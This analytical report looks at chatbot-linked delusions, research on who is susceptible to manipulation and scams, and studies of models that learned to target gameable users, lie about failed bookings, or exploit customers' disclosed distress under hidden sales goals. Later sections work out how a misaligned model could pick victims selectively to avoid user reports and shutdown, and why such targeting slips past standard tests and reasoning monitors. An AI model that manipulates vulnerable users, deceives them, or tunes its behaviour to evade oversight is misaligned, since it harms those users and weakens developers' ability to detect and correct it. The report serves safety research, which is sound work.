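A developer could better test whether chatbots cause signs of psychosis and mania by introducing a safer model to randomly chosen users first. OpenAI estimates that its October 2025 update to GPT-5 reduced undesirable responses in sensitive conversations by 65% to 80%. If chatbots cause many of the signs that OpenAI detects, those signs should become less common among users who receive such an update than among those still waiting. If the signs come almost entirely from illnesses that users already had, the two groups should have similar rates. The comparison would measure only the accidental influence of an agreeable chatbot.

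## What predicts extreme susceptibility

Chat logs give a rough idea of how many users are in a vulnerable state, but they don't show who will become vulnerable next. Researchers who study false confessions, hypnosis, fraud and phishing have all looked for ways to predict who will be susceptible. Some of their predictors are lasting traits, such as a poor memory, and others are temporary circumstances, such as a week without proper sleep. Traits identify the same people year after year, but almost anyone can experience the temporary circumstances.

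### Lasting traits

Interrogative suggestibility is the tendency to go along with misleading questions. The psychologist Gisli Gudjonsson developed the standard test for it. An interviewer reads out a short story, asks leading questions about it, tells the person that some answers were wrong, and asks again. *How do omission and commission errors of trait memory distrust relate* explains that the test counts how often the person accepts a false suggestion (Yield) and how often they change an answer after criticism (Shift). People are most suggestible in this sense when they doubt their own memory and readily trust others.

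*European exonerations* lists suggestibility among the risk factors for false confessions, along with youth, intellectual disability, mental illness and long interrogations. But the Gudjonsson suggestibility test can fail to predict how people respond, even on tasks close to the one it was built for. In *False memories and biased judgments for physical touch*, an experiment with about 170 people, total Gudjonsson scores had no detectable effect on what people remembered after a misleading report.

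Hypnotic suggestibility is how strongly someone responds to direct suggestions, such as being told their arm is too stiff to bend. *Hypnosis as a Mechanism of Emotion Regulation and Self-Integration* classifies 10–15% of people as highly suggestible and describes the trait as fairly stable over a lifetime. At that rate, 120 to 180 million of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users would score high, which is too many for a high score to identify one person in a million.

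Researchers disagree about how hypnotic responsiveness is distributed. Many describe a bell curve, but *HGSHS-5:G*, a study of a shortened hypnosis scale, notes that early work on another scale found two peaks. Two peaks would suggest a separate group of responsive people, like the mixture in the second section. Neither shape would show how responsive the most responsive people are, because the usual scales offer only about a dozen suggestions and anyone who responds to all of them gets the same top score.

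An existing psychotic illness is probably a much stronger predictor of delusions involving chatbots. In Scott Alexander's survey, about a third of the cases he could classify were people who already had one. If 1% to 3% of people have had such an illness, those people were roughly 15 to 45 times as likely as everyone else to become a case. Even so, at Alexander's overall rate of one case per 10,000 people a year, at most about one in 300 people with a psychotic illness would become a case in a given year.

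Cognitive decline has a less consistent effect. In *Susceptibility to Scams in Older Black and White Adults*, a one-unit drop in overall cognition was associated with about the same increase in susceptibility as 22 more years of age. But *Mild Cognitive Decline Is a Risk Factor for Scam Vulnerability* found no average difference in vulnerability between older people with and without cognitive decline. Among people with decline, those who scored better on a cognitive test were more vulnerable, perhaps because falling for a scam requires being able to follow the scammer's story.

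Most of this research relies on questionnaires, but Yu, Mottola and colleagues ran a mock scam on 644 people in the Chicago area, whose average age was 86 (*Vulnerability of Older Adults to Government Impersonation Scams*, 2023). Callers from an invented government agency said there had been suspicious activity on the person's retirement file. About a third answered or called back, and just over half of those, 16.4% of the whole group, went along with it.

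Dementia was equally common (14%) among people who fell for the scam and people who never picked up the phone, but rarer (4%) among those who picked up and were sceptical. Victims also scored about 0.4 standard deviations worse than sceptics on scam awareness, which means a randomly chosen victim would score worse than a randomly chosen sceptic only about 61% of the time.

Personality differences are similarly hard to use for prediction. In *The Role of Cognition, Personality, and Trust in Fraud Victimization*, Judges, Gallant and colleagues (2017) surveyed 151 older adults and found that fraud victims were less conscientious than others and rated their own cognition lower, but were no more trusting. In *We will make you like our research*, Modic, Anderson and Palomäki (2018) built a general persuadability scale from 54 questions about ten traits, including self-control, sensation seeking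 and attitudes to advertising. Its reliability was about 0.95 out of 1, which means that people's answers were consistent with one another, but such a scale can still be a poor guide to who will fall for a particular scam.

Susceptibility also depends on the offer. *Susceptibility to COVID-19 Scams* found that how genuine, risky or rewarding a scam looked was among the strongest influences on whether people of any age intended to respond. These judgements depend on the scam as well as the person, so a retired accountant might dismiss a lottery prize but believe a letter about unpaid tax.

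### Passing circumstances

The evidence on sleep comes from experiments, so it shows cause better than most of the research on traits does. Lo, Chong and colleagues (2016), in *Sleep deprivation increases formation of false memory*, kept young adults awake for a night, and in a second test limited adults and teenagers to five hours in bed for a week. In both age groups, people short of sleep were more likely to work misleading information into their memories. *How sleep and fatigue shape statements in evidence* describes an experiment in which sleep-deprived people were five times as likely to sign a false confession. It also cites an analysis of proven false confessions in which the interrogations averaged 16 hours.

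*The Effects of Risky Behaviors and Social Factors* (DeLiema, Gao and colleagues, 2024) has the best figures on loneliness and money. The survey covered 823 people aged 60 or over from households that US postal inspectors had identified as sending money to mail scammers. The table shows how several characteristics, each adjusted for the others, were related to the number of frauds people reported over the past year.

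| Characteristic | Difference in number of frauds |
|---|---|
| Buying both lottery tickets and scratch cards, compared with neither | 50% more |
| One point lonelier on a three-point scale | 46% more |
| One point higher on a four-point scale of risky habits, such as answering unknown callers | 44% more |
| Unlikely to be able to find $2,000 in an emergency | 30% more |
| Aged 80 or over, compared with 60 to 69 | No detectable difference |
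| Living with others | No detectable difference |

Together, the model's predictors explained 23% of the variation. Some of the rest is probably due to inaccurate reporting, since about a third of respondents said they had not paid any scammer that year. The direction of causation is also uncertain, because losing money to a fraudster can make a person poorer and lonelier.

Feeling lonely was a much better predictor than being alone. How often people saw or spoke to friends and family made no detectable difference, and neither did being married. The marriage result is weak evidence about grief, because someone widowed last month counted the same as someone widowed 20 years ago.

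In the mock government scam, however, victims, sceptics and people who didn't answer were almost equally lonely. One explanation is that prize and romance scams offer money or affection, which poor or lonely people want more, while a call about suspicious activity works by causing worry. The samples also differed financially, as over a third of the mail fraud group would have struggled to find $2,000, while only about 5% of the Chicago group were financially fragile.

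Being busy or new to a job can also make people easier to deceive. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that multitasking severely impairs the ability to spot phishing, the use of fake messages to get someone to click a harmful link or give away a password. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) followed more than 1,300 employees through a year of simulated phishing. During hiring periods, new staff made up less than 10% of the workforce but about 25% of those who fell for the emails, so a new employee was at least three times as likely as a colleague to be caught. Most new employees presumably become harder to fool once they learn what normal payroll emails look like.

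The evidence on drug use is much thinner. Some drugs can trigger psychosis. One of the 19 people in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* talked with a chatbot about the hallucinogen DMT and later tried to found a church, but a single case can't show whether the drug played any part.

### Repeat clickers and repeat fraud victims

If a small group of people were far more susceptible than everyone else, the same people should be fooled repeatedly. *Phishing in Organizations* (2021) looked for this pattern at a company that sent 14,733 employees eight simulated phishing emails each over 15 months. About 32% clicked at least once. Of those, 31% (1,448 people) clicked at least twice, and one employee fell for six of the eight.

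Some people would click twice by bad luck even if everyone were equally susceptible. The employees clicked 6,680 times, or on 5.7% of the emails. If those clicks had been distributed randomly among employees, about 1,060 would have clicked at least twice. The actual number was about 37% higher, partly because only some employees saw warnings on suspicious emails. Chance alone would therefore produce most of the repeat clickers at this company. In *Sustaining Cyber Awareness*, too, about 70% of the people who fell for one email never fell for another.

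Hydari and colleagues had a longer record, covering 19,341 university staff and 17 phishing tests. People who clicked in one test clicked in the next 20% of the time, compared with 9% for people who hadn't clicked. This could be because some people are always more likely to click, or because clicking changes what a person does next time, for example by teaching them that nothing bad happens.

The researchers compared people with similar histories and adjusted for each person's general tendency to click, in order to separate the effect of the experience of clicking from lasting differences between people. They estimate that the experience adds between 1.4 and 7.1 points, and they attribute most repeat clicking to lasting differences. If the effect is 7.1 points, though, lasting differences would account for only about a third of the gap.

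The gap also limits how well lasting differences could predict who clicks. For a yes-or-no outcome like this, the gap roughly equals the correlation between one test and the next. Even if lasting differences caused all of that correlation, they would explain only about 11% of the variation in who clicks on a given email.

Mail fraud is much more concentrated. *Insights Into Mail Fraud Come From Scammers' Own Records* (National Institute of Justice, 2025) describes databases that investigators seized from four scams, covering nearly 1.4 million victims and 11.9 million payments over almost two decades. About 62% of victims paid more than once. *Using Scammers' Data to Estimate the Impact and Importance* (Langton, DeLiema and colleagues, 2025) reports that 8.8% of victims paid more than 20 times. These victims lost $1,771 each on average, compared with $251 for all victims, and supplied 62%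 of the scammers' revenue.

These records don't include how many letters each person received. Scammers had an incentive to write more often to people who had already paid, so some of the concentration may reflect their choice of targets. The second payment came an average of 201 days after the first, but among people who paid more than 20 times, later payments were about 20 days apart. Paying may have made people more susceptible, or scammers may have written to them more often. The gaps are also shorter because anyone who makes more than 20 payments in a limited period must make them close together.

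The phishing tests had a fixed schedule, while the scammers could concentrate on whoever responded. A chatbot is closer to the scammers in this respect, since it can continue a conversation as long as the user keeps replying.

### Nineteen people who became deluded

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals* analyzes roughly 391,000 messages from participants' 4,761 conversations with chatbots, mostly GPT-4o. The researchers recruited participants between September 2025 and January 2026, partly through a support group for people harmed by chatbots. They defined 28 features a message might have, such as a claim by the chatbot to be conscious, and used a Gemini model to label every message. On a sample of 560 messages, the model agreed with the majority of human raters 78% of the time.

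The same patterns recurred across the logs:

- The chatbot attributed grand significance to the user or their ideas in 37.5% of its messages, for example by calling an idea worth billions.
- It implied that it had feelings or consciousness in 21% of its messages, and all 19 users treated it as a person.
- After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it within the next three messages.
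- When either side expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as it was after other messages.

The users sent 82 messages about wanting to hurt other people. The chatbot discouraged violence in about 17% of these cases, and it encouraged or assisted the user in either 17% or 33% (the paper gives both figures). One user came to believe that OpenAI was committing genocide against conscious AIs and that its employees had to die. This user later died by suicide while messaging the chatbot. The beliefs in these logs could therefore lead to thoughts of serious violence as well as to odd theories about physics.

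The study is much less informative about who is at risk. The researchers excluded logs that showed no sign of delusion, and they had no comparison group of heavy users who stayed well. Only four participants gave their age and sex. Conversations with declarations of love tended to be longer, but the love may have prolonged them, or people who were already absorbed may have been more likely to declare it.

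### How flattery could strengthen a belief

Researchers have proposed that a flattering chatbot and a user can push each other towards a delusion. Suppose a man thinks his idea about gravity has a 1% chance of being right. He asks a chatbot about it, assuming the chatbot would praise the idea 90% of the time if it were right and 30% of the time if it were wrong. Each time the chatbot praises the idea, his odds that it is right should triple. If he treats each conversation as an independent opinion, praise in five conversations raises the odds from 1:99 to 243:99, which makes him 71% sure. After ten, he is more than 99% sure.

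He reasons correctly from a false assumption about the chatbot. If it praises every idea, its praise is no evidence, and his estimate should still be 1%. He can make this mistake just by misjudging how freely the chatbot agrees, without being gullible in general.

Two other effects could turn this into a loop. As the man becomes more confident, he writes more excitedly, and a chatbot that tends to match its user's tone replies just as excitedly. He may also spend less time with friends who would have told him the idea was nonsense. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals* cites psychological models in which an exaggerated idea is more likely to become a delusion when a person gets uncritical approval instead of ordinary disagreement. The loop can stop at any of these points, for example if he shows the idea to a physicist and believes her.

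Scams may work in a similar way. *Mental States*, an interview study of mobile phone scam victims, separates factors present from the start from emotions and biases that the scam reinforced. If persuasion can create some of the susceptibility it relies on, a test taken beforehand will miss that part. This may partly explain why a few people in Alexander's survey became psychotic without any known risk factor.

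### One susceptible type or many

If susceptibility were a single trait, people who scored high on one test of it should also score high on the others. Stein, Faerman and colleagues (2025) checked this in *Revisiting the domain of suggestion* by combining 55 correlations from 18 studies.

| Pair of tests | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Two tests of direct suggestion, such as hypnosis scales | 0.62 |
| Two tests of interrogative suggestibility | 0.86 |
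| One test of each kind | 0.07 |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, about 0.5% for the last row. Someone who responds strongly to a hypnotist is therefore hardly more likely than anyone else to give in to leading questions. The two traits also differ among psychiatric patients. Stein and colleagues cite research in which people with psychosis scored high on interrogative suggestibility but about average on direct suggestion, while people with dissociative disorders showed the opposite pattern.

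Susceptibility to fraud seems broader. DeLiema and colleagues asked about five kinds of scam, involving prizes, products, investments, charities and impersonated friends or partners. Nearly one person in 20 reported falling for all five, compared with about one in 540 expected if falling for one kind had no connection with falling for another. Some of them may have ticked every box carelessly, and more scammers may contact people who have already paid one. But these explanations seem unlikely to account for the whole 25-fold difference, so some people are probably open to many kinds of scam.

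Hydari and colleagues found that people who had clicked on one phishing email were especially likely to click on the next if the two used similar persuasive cues. An employee who fell for a fake message from the boss may therefore be more likely to fall for another than for a fake parcel delivery notice.

It is harder to say whether someone open to scams is also open to political arguments, delusions or emotional attachment, because the scam, phishing and political studies each measured one kind of influence on different people. Delusion and attachment occurred together in the 19 chat logs, where every user formed a bond with the chatbot. But all of these users had delusions and had spent a lot of time with a chatbot, so the overlap may be much smaller among ordinary users. The political experiments found broadly similar effects across groups, which doesn't suggest a distinct type of voter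 who believes everything.

Susceptibility is most likely a set of partly separate weaknesses, each of which gets worse at certain times, and a few people have several of them at once. Knowing that a woman once lost money to a fake charity would help predict whether she will fall for another scam, but probably wouldn't help much in predicting whether she will come to believe a chatbot is alive.

This makes extreme cases hard to identify in advance. Suppose a questionnaire explained 23% of the variation in susceptibility, as the mail fraud predictors did for the number of frauds, and that susceptibility and questionnaire scores both followed bell curves. A developer with 1.2 billion users wants to find the most susceptible one in 1,000, or 1.2 million people, and flags the 12 million users with the highest scores. The flagged group would include only about 250,000 of those 1.2 million, so the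 questionnaire would miss nearly four in five of them, and 98% of the flagged users would be false alarms.

Temporary causes of susceptibility also put more people at risk over time. If one in 10,000 of 1.2 billion users is extremely susceptible at any moment, that is 120,000 people. If the cause is a lasting trait, they are the same 120,000 all year. But if each spell of susceptibility lasts a month and occurs at random, about 1.4 million people will go through one in a year, and a test taken when they opened their accounts would have missed almost all of them.

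## How a model can single out susceptible users

A chatbot can pick out susceptible users from what they reveal in conversation, whereas questionnaires are poor at identifying the most susceptible people in advance. A user might reveal more than most questionnaires ask by writing at four in the morning that she has lost her job, hasn't slept for days and has nobody else to talk to.

A model that responded to signs of susceptibility could engage in selective targeting, manipulating only the few users who show them and behaving normally with the rest.

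### Why no search is necessary

A model can single out susceptible users without searching through millions of people or secretly coordinating between copies. Every copy runs on the same weights, so if training has produced a tendency to respond to a certain cue in a certain way, every copy has that tendency and shows it wherever the cue appears and nowhere else. Similarly, a spellchecker corrects "recieve" on a million computers without looking for people who misspell it.

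Many users volunteer cues that they may be susceptible. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) notes that users of AI companions routinely disclose distress and personal struggles, and that 72% of US teenagers have tried an AI companion and 52% use one regularly.

People also reveal things without meaning to. In 2024, Chen and colleagues reported that they could read a user's age, gender, education and social status from a Llama model's internal activity with more than 90% accuracy. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) shows that simple statistics on the users' wording predict the same characteristics almost as well without a language model. Chen's result is therefore weak evidence that the model builds an internal picture of its user. But to target people, a model needs only this information, which is already in the text it reads. The users in these conversations were role-played, so they may have given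 clearer clues than real people do.

### Learning to target from thumbs-up ratings

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed that a model can learn to target users selectively without anyone intending it. It studied chatbots trained on user ratings, which are free and reflect how much people enjoy the product. But some users, whom the researchers call "gameable", will give a thumbs up to a reply that harms them.

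They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that already had safety training, and repeated these steps:

1. The model replies to a large number of simulated users.
2. A second language model plays each user and rates the replies from 1 to 10.
3. The top sixteenth of conversations count as thumbs up, and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs down.
4. Training makes replies like the first group more likely and replies like the second group less likely.

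They did this in four settings, at first with only gameable users.

| Setting | What the user brings | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | A harmful urge, such as gambling | Encourage it |
| Booking | A request for a ticket, though the booking tool fails | Claim success, or steer the user away from booking |
| Advice | Doubts about trying something harmful for the first time | Play down the risks |
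| Politics | A question that hints at the user's opinion | Agree, however extreme the opinion |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. It also appeared in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, about three times as many as the Llama model has.

In the therapy setting, the researchers mixed gameable users with others who preferred sound advice. Each conversation began with notes like those in a chatbot's memory. The notes implied that gameable users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and that the others made their own decisions. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage their harmful urges while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

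Training can reward a model for singling out gameable users, as an example with invented ratings shows. Suppose gameable users rate encouragement 9 and sound advice 5, while other users rate encouragement 2 and sound advice 8. If 2% of users are gameable, a model that always gives sound advice averages 7.94, and one that always encourages averages 2.14. A model that encourages only the gameable users averages 8.02, the highest average possible with these ratings. This is only 0.08 points better than always giving sound advice, but the gain is 4 points in each conversation with a gameable user, and training updates the model based on individual conversations.

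The notes made the cue explicit, so Williams and colleagues also tested subtler cues, with half of the users gameable. In one version, gameable users differed from the others only in liking red instead of blue, and the model learned to target people who liked red. In another, both kinds of user began with identical messages, so the model had to tell them apart from their later replies. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with the others.

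### Tests and fixes that fell short

Williams and colleagues ran standard tests on the trained models to see whether a developer would notice the change. One sycophancy test checks whether a model changes its answer to a quiz question when the user suggests a different one. A toxicity test has the model complete unfinished sentences. Scores often barely moved even for models trained entirely on gameable users, and the model trained with 2% gameable users scored the same as the original. A quiz question contains no sign that the user is gullible, so it doesn't trigger the behaviour. Direct questions didn't reveal the behaviour either. When the researchers asked a targeting model whether it was ever excusable to recommend drug use, it said no.

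More realistic tests can also miss a rare cue. If the cue appears in one conversation in 10,000, a random sample of 1,000 conversations has about a 10% chance of including it. OpenAI's method of replaying past conversations would probably include a cue that appears this often, but the grader would still have to recognise the model's reply as harmful.

The researchers tried two remedies. The first, mixing ordinary safety training into every round, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when safety examples made up 75% of the data. It did improve the models' scores on the standard tests, so a developer who relied on those scores would have concluded that the remedy had worked.

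The second approach was to have another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking setting the model being trained stopped lying about successful bookings and instead learned to discourage users from booking at all, which is harder to notice. The filter also missed borderline conversations, and training on those was enough to produce clearly harmful replies in the therapy and politics settings.

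Reading the model's reasoning was not a reliable safeguard. When the researchers gave a targeting model a private space to think before replying, it nearly always claimed its harmful advice was for the user's own good, so a monitor looking for stated bad intentions would usually have found none.

### How far the experiment carries over to real users

These results come from small models and simulated users, and the cues in the main experiment were explicit. The 2% figure is also 200 times one in 10,000. The effect showed little sign of weakening as gameable users became rarer, but that may not continue indefinitely.

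Simulated users can also behave unlike real ones. In *PRISM-X* (2026), human users were less sycophantic than the models they talked to, while simulated users were more sycophantic than the models. Humans and models tended to make each other more sycophantic, but models became less sycophantic after a simulated user became more so. Training on real people could therefore turn out better or worse than the simulation suggests.

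Companies have tried training on real ratings. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) reports that training a deployed chatbot to earn "Love" reactions raised their frequency by up to 28%. The training also made the chatbot less helpful and raised the share of replies with a cheerful "Bye!" from 0.7% to 2.8%. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), on another commercial chatbot, concluded that predictions of users' ratings were unsuitable as a direct training target, partly because people often give a thumbs up at the end of a conversation, when flattery is common. The chatbot's developers used the predictions only to help rank candidate replies.

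Training on real ratings teaches models to exploit those ratings, and developers sometimes notice. A goodbye in one reply out of 36 is easy to spot, but a harmful reply that only one user in 10,000 receives would be much harder to find.

Users can also be gameable without being open to persuasion to do something gravely harmful. The simulated therapy users already had the harmful urge, and the model learned only to win their approval. To learn which users would sabotage a power station, a model would need a training signal related to sabotage, or would have to infer this from general knowledge of people.

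### Assistants with a hidden sales goal

A model may not need special training to exploit a weakness a user reveals. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, tested 15 models as customer service assistants. A company can give its assistant a goal hidden from customers, such as selling a particular product. In one scenario, an airline customer who is short of money asks whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. With no hidden goal, the assistant recommended the refund all 20 times. When told to promote the voucher, it recommended the voucher and gave the customer's tight finances as the reason.

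The experiment had four steps:

1. Ask the model repeatedly which of two options it recommends, and keep only scenarios in which it has a clear preference.
2. Make the other option the company's hidden goal.
3. Write two versions of the customer's message that differ by one sentence, such as whether money is extremely tight or not an issue.
4. Count how often the reply uses that sentence to push the customer, with and without the hidden goal.

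The targeting effect is how much more the goal raises the rate among vulnerable customers than among others. If the goal raised the rate from 2% to 20% for customers short of money, and from 1% to 9% for the others, the effect would be 18 minus 8, or 10 percentage points. The researchers collected 619,600 replies across 540 scenarios. The table gives the targeting effect for the nine open models.

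| Instruction to the assistant | Customer short of money | Customer in distress |
|---|---|---|
| Pursue the goal | 10.4 points | 6.7 points |
| Pursue it for a reward, thinking about the customer's wishes and fears | 15.8 points | 11.6 points |
| Pursue it but keep it hidden | 10.2 points | No clear effect |

Fourteen of the 15 models pushed the company's goal, and 12 targeted customers in distress or under financial strain. But customers with nobody to talk to fared no worse than others, and the open models were more likely to exploit a customer's expertise than a lack of knowledge.

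The models also differed greatly. Gemini-3.6-Flash, the newest Gemini model in the study, had targeting effects of about 20 points for both distress and money. GPT-6.1-sol pushed the hidden goal in at most 2.1% of its replies. GPT-5.4-mini pushed it fairly often but exploited money worries less when the customer was short of money. Developers can evidently prevent much of this behaviour, but newer models don't avoid it automatically.

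The company supplied the goal in this study, so it doesn't show a model pursuing an aim of its own. The model in the therapy experiment singled out some users and left the others alone, but these assistants pushed most kinds of customer and adapted the argument to what each one had disclosed. The conversations were single exchanges with invented customers, so the study measures what assistants write, not whether anyone follows the advice. Akbulut and colleagues found that how often a model tries to manipulate people is a poor guide to how well it succeeds.

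### Spotting the people who will change their minds

Targeting requires a model to predict who will respond. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had 1,035 people ask GPT-4o for everyday advice. In most cases, GPT-4o had a hidden aim, either harmful or benign. Participants rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Four language models then predicted each participant's second rating from the first rating and the transcript.

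The correlation between predicted and actual change was between 0.38 and 0.46, so the predictions explained about 14% to 21% of the variation. The models made these predictions after reading the whole conversation, and choosing people beforehand would presumably be harder. Information about participants' backgrounds and personalities clearly improved the predictions of only one of the four models, which suggests that a model might learn more about someone's susceptibility by talking to them than by reading their profile. All four models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may predict more accurately.

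Automatic detectors of manipulation did much worse. Shen and colleagues tested nine measures, and only a general rating of persuasiveness correlated significantly with how far people's beliefs moved, at 0.14.

Detectors are better at recognising what an assistant is doing. Jiang and colleagues trained detectors to distinguish replies that exploit a customer's disclosure from ordinary sales talk. The best were right 83% of the time when they could read the customer's message as well as the reply, compared with at most 62% for general-purpose models without this training. But they missed more cases when the customer really was vulnerable, perhaps because sympathetic and exploitative replies use many of the same words. They also did worse on kinds of vulnerability missing from their training.

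Other tests measure whether a model is willing to try. In *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) told models to argue for 600 claims, some of them encouraging serious crimes, and found that many complied. They measured attempts because an argument that fails in a test might still influence a vulnerable person who wasn't in it. This is sensible, but a model that behaves badly only after a certain cue could refuse every such request. Results from one test may also be poor predictors of results from another, since *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) found that models' rankings by how much they manipulate changed from task to task.

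### How many wrong people a model would pick

A model that targets rare users has the same false-alarm problem as a classifier that searches chat logs for rare events. Suppose one user in 10,000 is extremely susceptible, and the model recognises 90% of these people but also picks 1% of everyone else. Among a million users, it would pick 90 of the 100 susceptible people and 9,999 others, or about 111 others for each susceptible person.

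People the model targets by mistake might report the conversation. If it targets 111 of them for each susceptible person it reaches, and each independently has a 1% chance of reporting, the chance of at least one report is 1 − 0.99^111, or about two in three. This chance falls if the model makes fewer mistakes or people report them less often.

| Other users wrongly picked | Wrong people per right one | Chance of a report if 1% report | Chance of a report if 0.1% report |
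|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 111 | 67% | 11% |
| 0.1% | 11 | 11% | 1.1% |
| 0.01% | 1.1 | 1.1% | 0.1% |

These are the chances of a report when the model reaches only one susceptible person. A model with the accuracy in the last row would pick about 111 people who aren't susceptible by the time it had reached 100 who are. If each of those 111 had a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be back to 67%.

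The therapy model that had to identify gameable users by their replies was much less accurate. If its error rates stayed the same when only one user in 10,000 was gameable, it would behave harmfully with about 2,700 non-gameable users for each gameable one. Williams and colleagues expect these rates to change with the mix of users, because a model that is unsure about a user gains less from harmful behaviour when gameable users are rare.

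A model that needs only a few susceptible people can use a strict cut-off that misses most of them but picks very few others by mistake. Suppose it gives each user a score, and the scores of susceptible people and of everyone else follow bell curves of the same width. If one cut-off catches 90% of susceptible people and 1% of others, a stricter one would catch 46% of susceptible people and only 0.01% of others, or about two others for each susceptible person. An even stricter cut-off would pick about 15,000 susceptible people and only 1,200 others from 1.2 billion users.

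Real cues are unlikely to be this clean. A novelist drafting a monologue, a nurse asking about a patient and a teenager testing the chatbot could all write what a person in crisis would write. If one in 10,000 of 1.2 billion users does this convincingly, the model would wrongly single out 120,000 people, even with a stricter cut-off.

### Why scammers send implausible emails

Human fraudsters face the same trade-off. *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (Herley, 2012) argues that so many scam emails tell a story about a fortune in West Africa because most people recognise it as a fraud. Sending the email takes almost no work, but corresponding with everyone who replies takes a lot. A more believable email would attract more replies, many of them from people who would become suspicious before paying. An absurd one puts off nearly everyone except the most gullible, so the scammer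 doesn't have to identify them.

Herley's model has N people, of whom a fraction d would pay if approached. The scammer gains G from each of them and loses C on each approach to anyone else. If he approaches a fraction t of the people who would pay and a fraction f of the rest, his expected profit is

N × [d × t × G − (1 − d) × f × C].

Approaching everybody is profitable only if d, the share of people who would pay, is greater than C/(G + C), where G is the gain from a success and C is the cost of a failure. If one person in 100 would pay, the gain has to be more than 99 times the cost. When victims are rarer, the scammer has to be choosier and misses more of them. In one of Herley's examples, the gain is 20 times the cost, and the scammer can tell a likely victim from an unlikely one 95% of the time. The scammer profits most by approaching 68% of the people who would pay if they are one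 in 100 of the population, but only 6.5% of them if they are one in 10,000.

Susceptible chatbot users could select themselves by how they respond, without an absurd story to screen out everyone else. Most people who get a strange or overly flattering reply ignore it or change the subject, while a few ask for more and come back the next day. Users who are still talking to the model after a month are more likely than average to be susceptible, even if the model didn't try to select anyone.

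Herley also describes a catch-22 for scammers. A scammer needs many examples of victims to learn to recognise them accurately, but if victims are very rare, he can't find many until he can recognise them. A chatbot's scale could remove this obstacle. If one person in 10,000 is susceptible, there are 120,000 among 1.2 billion users, and Herley thinks hundreds of examples might be enough to train a very accurate classifier. A chatbot trained on user ratings would receive such examples automatically, but they would be examples of people who approved of bad advice. Examples of people whom a chatbot had talked into a grave act would still be extremely rare.

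### Cheap attempts and the risk of exposure

In Herley's model, if an attempt costs nothing, the best strategy is to approach everyone. A chatbot's attempts cost it almost nothing, because it is already talking to the user and the developer pays for the computing. But Herley assumes that online criminals run almost no risk of being caught. For a misaligned model, the main drawback of an attempt could be exposure, since the developer might retrain it or shut it down and so end all its future attempts. This would give the model a reason to be selective even though talking to users takes little effort.

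User reports are far from certain to expose the model. Most participants who had a manipulative adviser in Sabour and colleagues' study described it as helpful, so a reporting rate of 1% may be too high. Developers could also mistake a report that a chatbot had encouraged someone's delusion for a familiar complaint about flattery. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found that users notice when a chatbot flatters them, and that many blame a business decision to keep them engaged.

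A model that singles out susceptible users leaves much better evidence than a human fraudster does. The developer often has a record of the conversation and can rerun the same model on it with and without the suspected cue. Every copy of the model has the same tendency, so one confirmed case can expose the behaviour in all of them.

The model's chance of success depends heavily on what developers do with reports. Suppose that each susceptible person the model picks has a 1% chance of doing what it wants, each person it picks wrongly has a 1% chance of reporting it, and the developer shuts it down after the first report. If it picks 111 wrong people for each susceptible one, it has only a 0.9% chance of succeeding before the shutdown. The stricter cut-off, which picks about two wrong people for each susceptible one, raises that chance to 31%. But if the developer acts on only one report in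 100, the model has a 47% chance even with 111 wrong people for each susceptible one. Investigating isolated complaints could therefore protect users about as well as making susceptible people much harder to recognise.

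## What makes a user well placed to cause harm

A chatbot can often tell where a user works more easily than how susceptible she is. Someone who asks for help editing the shift notes for a dam has revealed her job. How much harm she could do depends on what that job lets her do and whether anyone else has to agree. The power to cause harm can come from money, access, expertise, authority or an audience, and some of these are much rarer than others.

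### Money

UBS's *Global Wealth Report 2026* covers 56 markets that hold over 92% of the world's wealth. In these markets, 58 million adults (1.5%) have more than $1 million each, and together they own 48.4% of the wealth. The roughly 1.6 billion adults with less than $10,000 own 0.6%. UBS also counts 3,302 billionaires, 19 of whom have more than $100 billion.

Wealth has a heavy tail. Each tenfold rise in wealth cuts the number of people by a factor of about 26 on average between $1 million and $1 billion, but by only about 13 between $1 billion and $100 billion. If the harm people could do were proportional to their money, ordinary millionaires could do more harm in total than billionaires because there are so many more of them. But some projects have a minimum price, and only about 3,300 people could afford one that costs $1 billion.

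A rich user usually causes harm through other people. One who wants an illegal laboratory needs scientists, suppliers and a bank, and any of them may ask questions. Most of what the user can do alone is legal, such as giving $50 million to a campaign group, and any harm then depends on what the group does with the money.

### Access

US security clearances give a rough count of people with one kind of access. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Fiscal Year 2019 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations* (2020) reports that 4,243,937 people were eligible for a clearance on 1 October 2019. Of these, 2,949,756 were "in access", meaning they had been briefed and could see classified information. That group included 1,251,958 people at the Top Secret level.

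More recently, ClearanceJobs, a careers site for people with clearances, reported about 5.5 million eligible people in early fiscal year 2026, with 2.2 to 2.4 million in access. These figures come from the Department of War. According to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026), they leave out four intelligence agencies and include people who have left their jobs. They therefore can't show whether the number of people in access has really fallen since 2019.

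Official US data on security clearances are often unreliable. The Government Accountability Office's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) checked 305 statistics from one quarter of 2024, such as processing times and the number of cleared people, and found 63% of them inaccurate or incomplete.

A security clearance is also a poor guide to how much harm someone could do. One person can leak secrets alone, as Edward Snowden did in 2013, but many cleared people presumably see little worth leaking. An engineer who runs a city's water pumps could do serious harm and may have no clearance.

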